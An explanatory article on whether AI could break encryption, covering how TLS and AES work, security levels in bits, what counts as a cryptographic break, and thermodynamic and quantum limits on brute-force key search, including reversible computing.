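# Could AI break encryption? Physical limits, mathematical limits and the record so far

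## What does it mean to break encryption?

Encryption turns a readable message into text that looks random and that only someone with the right key can turn back. Cryptographers call the readable message the plaintext, the scrambled one the ciphertext, and the procedure that converts between them a cipher. The key is a string of bits, typically 128 or 256 of them for the ciphers that encrypt most traffic.

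In a symmetric cipher, sender and receiver share one secret key. The main example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST, the US standards institute, adopted in 2001. The version with a 128-bit key is the most widely used, according to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026). Two strangers who want to use a symmetric cipher first need a way to agree on a key, which public-key cryptography provides. Each party has two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The link between the keys lets strangers agree on a secret or check a signature.

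None of these methods is secret. Designers follow a rule, named after the nineteenth-century linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a leaked key in moments, while replacing a leaked design takes years. Publishing a design also lets outsiders attack it before anyone depends on it. An AI system that has read every cipher specification has therefore learned nothing the designers were relying on to keep the system secure.

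### One secure connection

Browsers load secure web pages using a protocol called Transport Layer Security, or TLS. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* is the public specification of the current version. It assumes an attacker who has complete control of the network and can read, alter, delay or inject anything sent over it. Against that attacker, TLS aims to keep the contents private, expose any tampering and prove that the server is the right one. It does not hide how much data is sent.

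The connection starts with key agreement. The browser sends a random number, a list of the ciphers it supports and a "key share". The server sends back a key share, and each side combines the two into the same secret. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a public number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a, the server picks b and sends g^b, and both can then compute g^(ab). The arithmetic takes place in a finite system of numbers, or on an elliptic curve, where powers are easy to compute and hard to undo. An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b, and the known way to find the shared secret is to work back from g^a to a, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Some connections now also use ML-KEM, a newer method that its designers intend to withstand quantum computers. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that ML-KEM needs 2,272 bytes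 of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve exchange, and that over 35% of the non-automated web traffic at Cloudflare, a large network company, uses post-quantum encryption.

Key agreement alone does not prove the server's identity, so an interceptor could run the exchange separately with each side. To prevent this, the server also sends a certificate that ties a public key to the site's name. It then signs the handshake with the matching private key, and the browser checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key should be unable to produce a valid signature.

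A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. TLS uses a hash function to derive the working keys from the shared secret and to compute a check value that lets each side confirm that both saw the same handshake. After the handshake, a symmetric cipher such as AES encrypts the traffic, and a tag sent with it exposes any alteration.

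What an attacker gains depends on which of these parts fails. Someone who records a connection and later breaks its key agreement can read the recording, even years afterwards. Someone who can forge the server's signature can impersonate the site from then on but still can't read old recordings, because TLS 1.3 uses fresh key shares for each connection. Someone who can break AES can read the contents without attacking the handshake. The parts can also fail separately. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, points out that a large quantum computer would break today's elliptic-curve key exchange and signatures, but not AES or the standard hash functions.

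### Security level in bits

Cryptographers measure strength by the work an attacker has to do. Under NIST's glossary definition of *security strength*, a system has S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations. A symmetric cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, and an attacker who tries them one by one (exhaustive search, or brute force) finds the right one after half of them on average. If nobody knows a better attack, the cipher has 128 bits of security.

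For everything else, key length and security level differ, as Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé explain in *Universal security*. A hash function with an h-bit output offers at most h/2 bits of security against collisions, because 2^(h/2) inputs form enough pairs for two outputs to match by chance. An elliptic curve's security level is also about half its key length, since the best known attack takes about the square root of the number of points on the curve. RSA, an older public-key method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and the known factoring methods are so much faster than blind search that the number has to be very long. A table in Crypto++'s *Security Level* matches the 128-bit level with a 256-bit curve or a 3,072-bit RSA number.

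RSA's security levels are extrapolated from smaller factorizations. In 2009 a team factored a 768-bit RSA number in roughly a year on 2,000 processor cores. Lenstra and colleagues extrapolated from that result using a formula for how the running time grows. They estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about 1,200 times harder to factor, and that 2,048-bit RSA has a security level of about 106 bits. The Crypto++ table lists 112 bits. The six-bit difference is a factor of 64 in the work required, which gives some idea of how uncertain these figures are.

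The scale is meaningful only with a stated speed. The fastest cryptographic computation on Earth is probably the Bitcoin network, which computes more than 10^21 hashes per second, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026). Its machines can compute only one fixed function and could not try AES keys, so the right-hand column below is only a comparison of size.

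| Operations | One machine, a billion per second | 10^21 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 18 minutes | about a billionth of a second |
| 2^80 | 38 million years | 20 minutes |
| 2^128 | 10^22 years | 11 billion years |
| 2^256 | 4 × 10^60 years | 4 × 10^48 years |

NIST no longer accepts 80 bits of security as sufficient, and the table shows why. At 128 bits, an attack would take close to the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster offsets only about ten bits.

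### Grades of "broken"

Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, a rumour spread that AI had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Metz recounts in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this about one of the leading AI laboratories "from a few people". But the weakness that the AI company Anthropic announced on 30 November was theoretical, affected a different kind of encryption and had no practical consequences for systems in use. Some of the confusion came from the word "broken", which cryptographers use for several very different events.

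The mildest kind of break is an attack that beats exhaustive search on paper. In 2011 The Register reported a method up to five times faster than any before it, under the headline *AES crypto broken by 'groundbreaking' attack*. The underlying paper, *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011), describes how to recover a 128-bit AES key in 2^126.1 operations instead of 2^128. At the Bitcoin network's pace, that would shorten the job from 11 billion years to about 3 billion. Gstir and Schläffer, in *Fast Software Encryption Attacks on AES*, describe the method as an exhaustive search that avoids recomputing the whole cipher for every key. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that it posed no threat to the practical use of AES.

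Other attacks can be run, but only on a weakened version of the cipher. AES scrambles its input in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. These attacks don't decrypt real messages, which are encrypted with all the rounds. The work required rises steeply as rounds are added. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) cites an attack on five rounds that takes 2^16.5 operations, which a laptop could finish almost at once, and one on six rounds that takes 2^44.

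Most people take "broken" to mean that someone has recovered a real key. The 768-bit factorisation comes close. The number was a public challenge and protected nobody's data, but the computation finished, and it showed that real RSA keys of that length could be recovered the same way.

An attacker can also steal the key from a server's memory or read the message on a phone after the phone has decrypted it. This is as bad for the victim as a mathematical break, and usually far easier for the attacker. Aumasson estimates the chance that a reader's device has some remotely exploitable flaw at close to 1, and an intruder who uses such a flaw can copy keys of any length.

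Aumasson proposed four labels for what an attack does to a cipher. The cipher is "analyzed" if the attack is no better than brute force once all the resources it needs are counted, and "attacked" if the attack is better but nowhere near feasible, such as one that takes 2^220 operations against a 256-bit key. It is "wounded" if the attack takes around 2^100 operations, where further improvement might make it feasible, and "broken" if it takes about 2^80. Aumasson argues that ciphers use more rounds than they need, and these thresholds favor that argument. But they also fit what current computing power can do, since the Bitcoin network would take about 40 years to perform 2^100 operations and 20 minutes to perform 2^80.

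A theoretical attack deserves attention if it leads to a practical one, and only some do. Cryptanalysts published a collision attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and a refined version produced a collision in 2017. For the cipher ChaCha, an alternative to AES, the best estimate of the work an attack needs fell from 2^248 operations in 2008 to 2^235 in 2019. That cut the work by a factor of about eight thousand but brought no message closer to exposure.

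### What the attacker has to start with

The number of operations means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and do and what counts as success. The weakest attacker has only ciphertext. A stronger one also knows some of the matching plaintext, which is common because web pages and file formats begin in predictable ways. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have messages they choose encrypted under the unknown key, and then studies the results for clues to the key. This can happen in practice when someone emails a company and then watches the company's encrypted backup, because the email is part of the plaintext. Designers want a cipher to withstand chosen-plaintext attacks because it will then also withstand attackers who can do less.

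An attack that takes few operations can still be impractical if it needs too much data. Aumasson mentions an attack on MISTY1, an internationally standardised cipher that works on 64-bit blocks. The attack takes only 2^70 operations, which is very few by the table above. But it needs the encryption of all 2^64 possible blocks under the victim's key, nearly 150 billion gigabytes. An attacker who had collected all that could decrypt any block by looking it up, without the key.

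### Cost on paper and cost at real sizes

Theorists often describe an attack by its asymptotic complexity, which is how the work grows as keys get longer without limit. The owner of an actual key needs to know the concrete complexity, which is the work at the length in use. An attack can be better by the first measure and worse by the second. Suppose one attack on an n-bit key takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes 2^(40√n). The new attack's work grows far more slowly, and it takes fewer operations for every key longer than 6,400 bits. But at 256 bits it takes 2^640 operations, while the old attack takes 2^128.

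Anthropic's result of 30 November is of this type. Its unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and its companion signature standard ML-DSA, and the algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier ones. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the algorithm is "dramatically slower" than existing methods at real key sizes. Outside reviewers estimated that it would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). That is about 2^1000 operations, while trying every 256-bit AES key takes 2^256 attempts. The reviewers still took the finding seriously, because it suggests that lengthening the keys in certain ways would add much less security than people had believed, and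 they expect others to improve the attack.

Memory further complicates estimates of how hard an attack is. Aumasson gives the example of an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 steps and 2^99 units of memory. It takes 268 million times fewer steps than brute force, but 268 million processors searching in parallel would finish a brute-force search in the same time and would be much easier to build than a memory of that size. NIST addresses this in its post-quantum standards by using AES-256 as a benchmark. To qualify for the top category, a scheme must take at least about as many resources to attack as a key search on AES-256, by every measure NIST considers relevant.

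### Four protections

Four things can protect an encrypted message from an attacker. The first is the energy needed to try each key. Thermodynamics sets a minimum, the Landauer bound, on the heat a computer gives off when it erases a bit. Lenstra and colleagues estimated that a brute-force attack on AES-128 with hardware from about 2010 would use enough energy to bring all the water on Earth to the boil sixteen thousand times. The second is perfect secrecy, a concept from information theory, in which the ciphertext does not contain enough information to single out the message. The ciphers in a TLS connection do not have perfect secrecy. They rely on the third protection, assumed mathematical hardness. Nobody has found a fast way to factor large numbers, compute discrete logarithms or shortcut AES, and nobody has proved that no such way exists. The fourth is sound implementation, including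 how people choose their keys, and the other three all depend on it. Rescorla warns that if two parties derive their shared TLS key from a password, an attacker who observes the handshake can guess passwords until one fits, even if the cipher is strong.

A very capable AI system would affect these four unevenly. Intelligence can't lower the minimum heat of erasing a bit, but a better algorithm could make most of the trials unnecessary, and the energy calculation would then no longer apply. Where a ciphertext fits every possible message equally well, no amount of reasoning can recover the message. Assumed hardness is more vulnerable, because the evidence for it is that capable people have looked for fast methods and failed, and an AI system might search further than they did. Faulty software is the most vulnerable, since attackers can exploit it without any new mathematics. AES could stay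 out of reach of brute force forever even if RSA fell to a new algorithm and a thief could read the messages on an unpatched phone.

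## How much energy would trying every key take?

A computer that tries keys uses energy on every trial. Engineers keep reducing that amount, but thermodynamics sets a minimum for ordinary computers, called the Landauer bound. Even at this minimum, searching blindly for a 256-bit key would take so much energy that no improvement in hardware could make it possible, though the minimum for a 128-bit key is surprisingly low.

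### The heat of erasing one bit

The bound dates from 1961, when the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. He pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the right-hand valley, wherever it started.

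Someone who knows where the particle is can do this with no net use of energy. If it is already on the right, they leave it alone. If it is on the left, they push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side. But a computer applies the same procedure whatever the bit holds, and Landauer showed that no single procedure can work for both positions without friction. Frictionless motion can always run in reverse, and in reverse this procedure would have to send a particle from one starting point to two different places, which the laws of mechanics forbid. So erasing an unknown bit needs friction, which gives off heat.

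The amount of heat follows from entropy, which is k ln W for a system that could be in any of W microscopic states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 sets it to a known value, such as 1. This halves W and lowers the entropy by k ln 2, or about 0.693k. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. At temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 K).

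The same reasoning covers any operation that merges several inputs into one output, as most logic gates do. Landauer calculated that a three-bit machine whose cycle maps eight possible states onto four must dissipate at least 1.18 kT per cycle. His argument doesn't guarantee that any device can reach this minimum, and he applied it only to information that is actually lost. If the data are predictable, a procedure tailored to them can reset them with less energy.

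### Testing the bound

A direct test came only after half a century, because the heat involved is no larger than the energy of random molecular motion. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, recreated Landauer's two valleys by trapping a two-micrometre glass bead in water with a laser beam that switched rapidly between two points. The bead could rest at either point. At full laser power, the barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have stayed on one side for most of an hour.

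To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water past the bead with slowly increasing force, so that drag carried the bead to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. A camera tracked the bead about 500 times a second, and the team used its path and the applied force to calculate the heat released. They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles, covering both starting positions. Fast erasures released much more heat than the bound requires. As the team lengthened the pushing phase towards 40 seconds, the average settled at the bound, kT ln 2. The average did not fall below the bound, but some individual runs did, because a chance kick from the water had moved the bead without work from the applied force.

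The erasure worked at most about 95% of the time. This complicates the result because an operation that sometimes fails destroys less information and so has a lower minimum energy, about 0.49 kT at 95% success by the team's own formula. In a longer account, *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto approximated perfect erasure by averaging only the runs that ended on the correct side. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a further test that used electronic feedback to create the valleys. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews other experiments with trapped particles.

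Not everyone accepts the conclusions drawn from these experiments. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) argues that the experimenters counted the heat from the bead but left out the work of reshaping the valleys, which it estimates at several kT or more. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) defends the bound on the grounds that it follows from well-tested statistical physics, regardless of the bead experiments, and cites a confirmation with a single atom. The dispute matters little for encryption, because any work the experimenters missed would increase the energy an attacker needs.

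A measurement on ordinary electronics is more relevant to codebreaking. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) erased a bit in a silicon memory cell 1,998 times while counting single electrons. The cell never reached the bound, even with effectively unlimited time, and it became less efficient as they made the erasure more reliable. The bead had two energy valleys, but the memory cell has only one, which the control voltage can shift. Each erasure therefore starts with the charge out of equilibrium, and the charge releases extra heat as it settles, however slowly the erasure is done. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in most circuits made from transistors and capacitors.

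### Schneier's counter

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier used the bound in an argument about key length in his textbook *Applied Cryptography* (1996). He reprinted the passage in *The Doghouse* (2009), a blog post mocking a product with a 49,152-bit key. He told a commenter that he "went for the extreme" because he had already discussed cracking keys with viruses and biochips earlier in the book.

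Schneier's attacker has an ideal computer that only counts through every possible key. Each step changes one bit, which takes kT of energy. The computer runs at 3.2 K, which he took as the temperature of the universe, because running any colder would take extra energy for refrigeration. A bit change then takes 4.4 × 10^-23 joules. The Sun puts out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, enough for 2.7 × 10^56 changes, which would take a 187-bit counter through all its values. Capturing everything the Sun emits for 32 years adds five bits, making 192. A supernova releases around 10^44 joules, not counting neutrinos, which Schneier said would be enough for a 219-bit counter, though his figures give 220. He concluded that no machine made of matter and taking up space would ever find a 256-bit key by brute force.

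One reader, Jack Mott, extended the calculation to 256 bits in a message quoted in *Re: key bit lengths* (1996) and arrived at the energy of 509,485,193 supernovae. That figure is right if it includes the energy carried by neutrinos, which is about a hundred times the rest of a supernova's output. Without the neutrinos, it would take 51 billion supernovae.

Schneier commented under the blog post that he would be happy for someone to update the physics. The minimum energy per bit is kT ln 2 rather than kT, and the background temperature of space is 2.7 K. These corrections reduce the energy per bit by about 40%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The Sun's yearly output could run a 188-bit counter, and a supernova could run a 221-bit one.

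Assuming one erasure per key underestimates the energy an ordinary computer would need. Schneier noted that his computer would have no energy left to do anything useful with the counter, such as testing a key. In a real search, the erasures come from that testing. The computer decrypts some data with a candidate key, checks the result and overwrites its working memory for the next candidate, which erases thousands of bits per key. Strictly speaking, counting doesn't have to erase anything, since anyone who sees the new value can work out the old one. A computer designed to discard nothing would avoid the erasures in testing too. *septillion operations per second* (Goldberg, 2001) makes this objection to Schneier's argument, and Landauer's *Information is Physical* also says that no step of a computation has an unavoidable energy requirement.

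### The bill for 128 and 256 bits

A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all at 300 K, with one bit erased per key, takes at least 9.8 × 10^17 joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours. The world's data centres use more electricity than that in a year. The average search, which ends halfway, would take about 135 terawatt-hours. A large country could supply that much energy, so the Landauer bound alone does not make a 128-bit key safe.

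Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, did a similar calculation for a single large data centre drawing 65 megawatts for five years. If it ran at the bound, it would have about a 1% chance of finding one 128-bit key. Riedinger's formula also includes the extra energy that quantum mechanics requires for faster computation, but this is negligible over five years.

Cooling the computer doesn't save energy for an attacker on Earth. Each erasure at 2.7 K releases about 111 times less heat than at 300 K, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat up to room temperature. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy is the same as at 300 K. The low temperature saves energy only for a computer in deep space that can radiate its heat away.

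Even at 2.7 K, trying every 256-bit key is infeasible, because 2^256 erasures take 3 × 10^54 joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield 1.8 × 10^47 joules, so the search would use up about 17 million Suns. Riedinger finds that an attacker with all the energy the Sun will radiate over its remaining five billion years or so would still have only about a 3 in 100 billion chance of success.

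### How far real hardware is from the bound

Nobody builds machines to search for AES keys on a large scale, but Bitcoin miners do something similar. They compute a hash function repeatedly on slightly different inputs, and since electricity is one of their main costs, hardware manufacturers compete on energy per hash. The energy used for one hash is a reasonable estimate of the energy needed to try one key. It could easily be off by a factor of ten, but that is equivalent to a difference of only about three bits in key length.

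Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) gives a rate of 580 trillion hashes a second at 5,510 watts, or 9.5 × 10^-12 joules per hash. ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026* still lists the machine among the leading models. Each hash uses 3.3 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature.

| Key length | Bound at 300 K | Bound at 2.7 K | At 9.5 × 10^-12 J per trial |
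|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 3.5 × 10^3 J | 31 J | 1.1 × 10^13 J |
| 128 bits | 9.8 × 10^17 J | 8.8 × 10^15 J | 3.2 × 10^27 J |
| 192 bits | 1.8 × 10^37 J | 1.6 × 10^35 J | 6.0 × 10^46 J |
| 256 bits | 3.3 × 10^56 J | 3.0 × 10^54 J | 1.1 × 10^66 J |

With hardware as efficient as this miner, trying every 128-bit key would take 3.2 × 10^27 joules, as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in nearly 600 years. That would bring all the planet's water to the boil about six times, compared with the 16,000 times that Lenstra and colleagues estimated for hardware from around 2010. A 128-bit key is therefore out of reach of brute force today because real computers are inefficient, and that could change.

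The inefficiency arises because each logic operation wastes energy and each hash takes many thousands of operations. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the bound per operation, and cited predictions that the circuits would reach the bound within a couple of decades. Even then, a conventional machine would use energy for every erasure in a trial. At 10,000 erasures per key, the 270 terawatt-hours for a 128-bit search would rise to 2.7 million.

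TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that the first specialised Bitcoin mining machine, in 2013, used 1,200 joules per trillion hashes. The energy per hash has halved about seven times since then. Reducing it to the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit would take another 32 halvings, or nearly sixty years at that pace. The memory-cell experiment suggests that ordinary circuits would stop improving before then.

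Better conventional hardware could give an attacker at most those 32 halvings, whether human engineers or an AI system designed it. With a machine at the bound, searching for a 128-bit key would take about as much energy as searching for a 96-bit key takes with today's miners. Searching for a 256-bit key would take about as much as a 224-bit key does now, which is still hopeless.

### Attacks that take fewer steps

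The energy argument multiplies the energy needed for each erasure by the number of keys. It therefore limits an attacker who has to try keys blindly on a machine that erases information as it runs. It is not evidence that an attacker has to try every key.

Some cryptographic schemes get their security directly from thermodynamics. *Key Agreement and Oblivious Transfer from Free-Energy Limitations* (2022) proposes methods that stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided the attacker has limited usable energy. AES has no such guarantee, since its security rests on the assumption that breaking it is computationally hard.

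If someone found an attack on a 256-bit cipher that took 2^100 steps, with one erasure per step, the minimum energy at room temperature would fall from 3.3 × 10^56 joules to 3.6 × 10^9, or about one megawatt-hour. The key length and the Landauer bound would not have changed. Schneier made the same point in the post about the 49,152-bit key, where he said that the whole purpose of cryptanalysis is to find shortcuts past brute force.

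## Can reversible or quantum computers get round the energy bound?

In principle, both can. The Landauer bound applies only when a computer erases information, and a reversible computer can test keys without erasing any. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm needs far fewer steps than there are keys, so its minimum energy is much lower even if it erases bits. A 256-bit key is still out of reach of both because the search would take too many steps, rather than because each step has a minimum energy.

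### Computing without erasing

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that physics sets no minimum on the heat released by a reversible operation, such as NOT, whose input can be worked out from its output. Landauer's argument for a minimum covers only operations that merge inputs, such as the AND of two bits, where an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs. John von Neumann was therefore wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

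Any computation can be built from reversible operations. The Toffoli gate is sufficient on its own. It takes three bits and returns three, leaving the first two unchanged and flipping the third only when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Because the first two bits are unchanged, applying the gate a second time restores the third.

The drawback of reversible gates is that a long computation leaves behind old inputs and intermediate results. The machine runs out of memory if it keeps them all, but erasing them releases the heat that the reversible gates had avoided. Landauer knew that these results could be kept, but thought this only postponed the erasure.

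Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved the problem in 1973 in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*. He pointed out that the computation that produced the trail can also remove it, so the trail is not random data. His machine computes the answer, recording each step, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the computation backwards, which undoes the recorded steps and leaves only the original input and the copy. The copying is reversible too. Bennett later explained in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that adding a number to a register that holds zero makes a copy, and subtracting the number again removes it.

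### A reversible key search

Suppose an attacker has some plaintext and the matching ciphertext. The machine holds a candidate key in a counter, next to a blank work area and a blank answer register. For each key it goes through four steps:

1. It encrypts the known plaintext under the candidate key and keeps every intermediate result in the work area.
2. It compares the result with the known ciphertext. Only if they match does it add the candidate key to the answer register.
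3. It runs the comparison and the encryption backwards, which clears the work area.
4. It adds one to the counter.

Every step has an inverse, so the machine can discard a wrong key without erasing anything. At the end, the answer register holds the right key. Blanking that register for the next search erases 128 bits, which takes at least 3.7 × 10^-19 joules at room temperature. The attacker needs slightly more than one block of known text, because a wrong key could match a single block by chance. *Quantum circuit for implementing AES S-box with low costs* (2025) gives the requirement as two blocks for AES-128 and three for AES-256.

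Retracing roughly doubles the running time. In Bennett's construction, a reversible Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) takes exactly 4v + 4λ + 5 steps to reproduce a v-step computation with an output of length λ. The first term is 4v rather than 2v because he split each original step into two simpler ones.

The recording also takes memory, one entry per step. For long computations, Bennett proposed working in segments and saving a checkpoint after each. If the computation has v steps and a checkpoint takes s units of memory, this reduces the total from about v units to about 2√(vs), but doubles the running time again. In 1989 he published a version that applies the idea repeatedly, with checkpoints of checkpoints. It needs only a logarithmic factor more memory than the original program, while its running time grows slightly faster than in proportion to the original's. A key search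 hardly needs these methods, because the machine clears its work area after every key. If testing a key takes 10,000 operations and each leaves one bit behind, the record fits in just over a kilobyte.

The more serious problem is speed. Bennett's physical model was a chain of chemical reactions, in which random molecular motion carries the computation forward and back. With no energy driving it forward, the computation wanders and takes about v² moves to complete v steps. If each step uses a small energy ε, less than kT, the computation drifts forward at a fraction ε/kT of its full speed. A machine that uses a hundredth of kT per step therefore runs at a hundredth of its full speed. Bennett's natural example was RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Its reaction can run in either direction, and cells use energy to keep it moving forward.

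A reversible machine that performs 20,000 operations per key, counting the retracing, and uses 0.01 kT per operation would need 2.8 × 10^20 joules, or 78,000 terawatt-hours, to try every 128-bit key at room temperature. That is about 1/35 of what a conventional machine would use at the Landauer bound with 10,000 erasures per key. To use only 270 terawatt-hours, the bound for a single erasure per key, the reversible machine would have to run at about 1/29,000 of its full speed. An attacker could make up for the lost speed by building more machines, each searching a different set of keys. With enough machines or enough time, the search has no fixed minimum energy.

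This assumes that the hardware makes no errors. A random error adds information, which the machine has to erase to carry on. Lloyd puts the minimum energy for correcting errors at kT ln 2 per bit, so the Landauer bound applies to error correction. Suppose one operation in 10^15 failed during a search of all 256-bit keys. Even at 2.7 K, the temperature of deep space, removing the errors would take at least 6 × 10^43 joules, about what the Sun will radiate in its remaining five billion years. No law fixes the error rate, so this is not a universal bound, but it shows how nearly perfect the hardware would have to be. Bennett acknowledged in his *Notes* that most discussions of the subject ignored hardware errors.

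### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Existing chips waste far more energy through abrupt switching than the Landauer bound requires for erasure. A conventional circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and then releases the stored energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so it can return most of that energy to the power supply. Designers combine this with reversible logic, because a circuit that has erased its inputs can't recover all the energy stored in them.

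Vaire Computing, a British start-up, is trying to turn the combination into a product. In May 2025 the company expected its components to halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this (Kahn, 2025). In Vaire's own tests in August 2025, its test chip, Ice River, used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which would be a similar saving of 29%. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had worked harder on the circuit that recycles the energy than on the logic, which consisted of adders and shift registers. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described the technology as promising but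 in need of further demonstrations.

A 30% saving would let a codebreaker attack keys half a bit longer. Slower operation could save more. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips do the same work for half the electricity. But *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated adiabatic gates in a modern manufacturing process and found three kinds of loss that remain even at low speed. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and operations to retrace their steps. The design tool *RENESIS* (2026) compares this overhead with the energy recovered for each circuit, since the saving doesn't always justify the overhead.

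In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) notes that adiabatic silicon circuits still move thousands of kT of energy at every logic node. He proposes using the spins of single electrons in a quantum-computing chip to run ordinary reversible logic. With the losses he assumes for an existing device, a gate would use about 100 times kT ln 2 at 4 K, and a better design could go below kT ln 2. Nobody has yet measured such a gate.

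Superconducting circuits have come closer to the bound. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports devices that go below it. This is consistent with Landauer's argument, because a shift register moves bits without erasing them. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at −269°C, and the energy used for cooling cancels much of its advantage over ordinary chips.

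None of this has produced a machine that can try keys, which would need many thousands of gates working together at very low error rates. But no known physical law rules out such a machine, and a capable AI system might speed up the engineering.

### Energy as a speed limit

A reversible computer still needs energy to run, even if it gets all of it back. Quantum mechanics limits how fast it can run with a given amount of energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level takes at least h/(4E) to change from one state to another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

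*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short derivation. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E_n, each with a weight p_n, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state has a real part equal to the sum of p_n cos(2πE_n t/h) and an imaginary part built from the matching sines. The two states are perfectly distinguishable only when both parts are zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term shows that when the imaginary part is zero, the real part is at least 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy. The two parts therefore can't both be zero before t = h/4E.

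A computer with energy E can thus perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or 6 × 10^33 per joule. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't help, since each one then runs proportionately slower. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* stresses that the machine needs this energy to compute but doesn't have to turn it into heat. The limit therefore applies to reversible and quantum computers as well.

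Lloyd used the Margolus–Levitin theorem to calculate that an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, if all that mass were available as energy (E = mc²). Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd cites criticism that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the calculation a sounder basis.

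Nobody could build the ultimate laptop with any known technology. To use all its memory, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to expel its errors as heat. Even with fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, a one-litre machine would need 4 × 10^26 watts flowing through it, slightly more than the Sun's output.

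The limit gives a key very little protection. At this rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would perform 3.2 × 10^75 operations a second and complete 2^256 steps in about 36 seconds. At 20,000 steps per key, a full search would take eight days. Lloyd also estimates a rate of about 10^40 operations a second per kilogram for ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus and uses electromagnetic forces for logic. An Earth made of such computers would take about 60,000 years for 2^256 steps, or 1.2 billion years at 20,000 steps per key.

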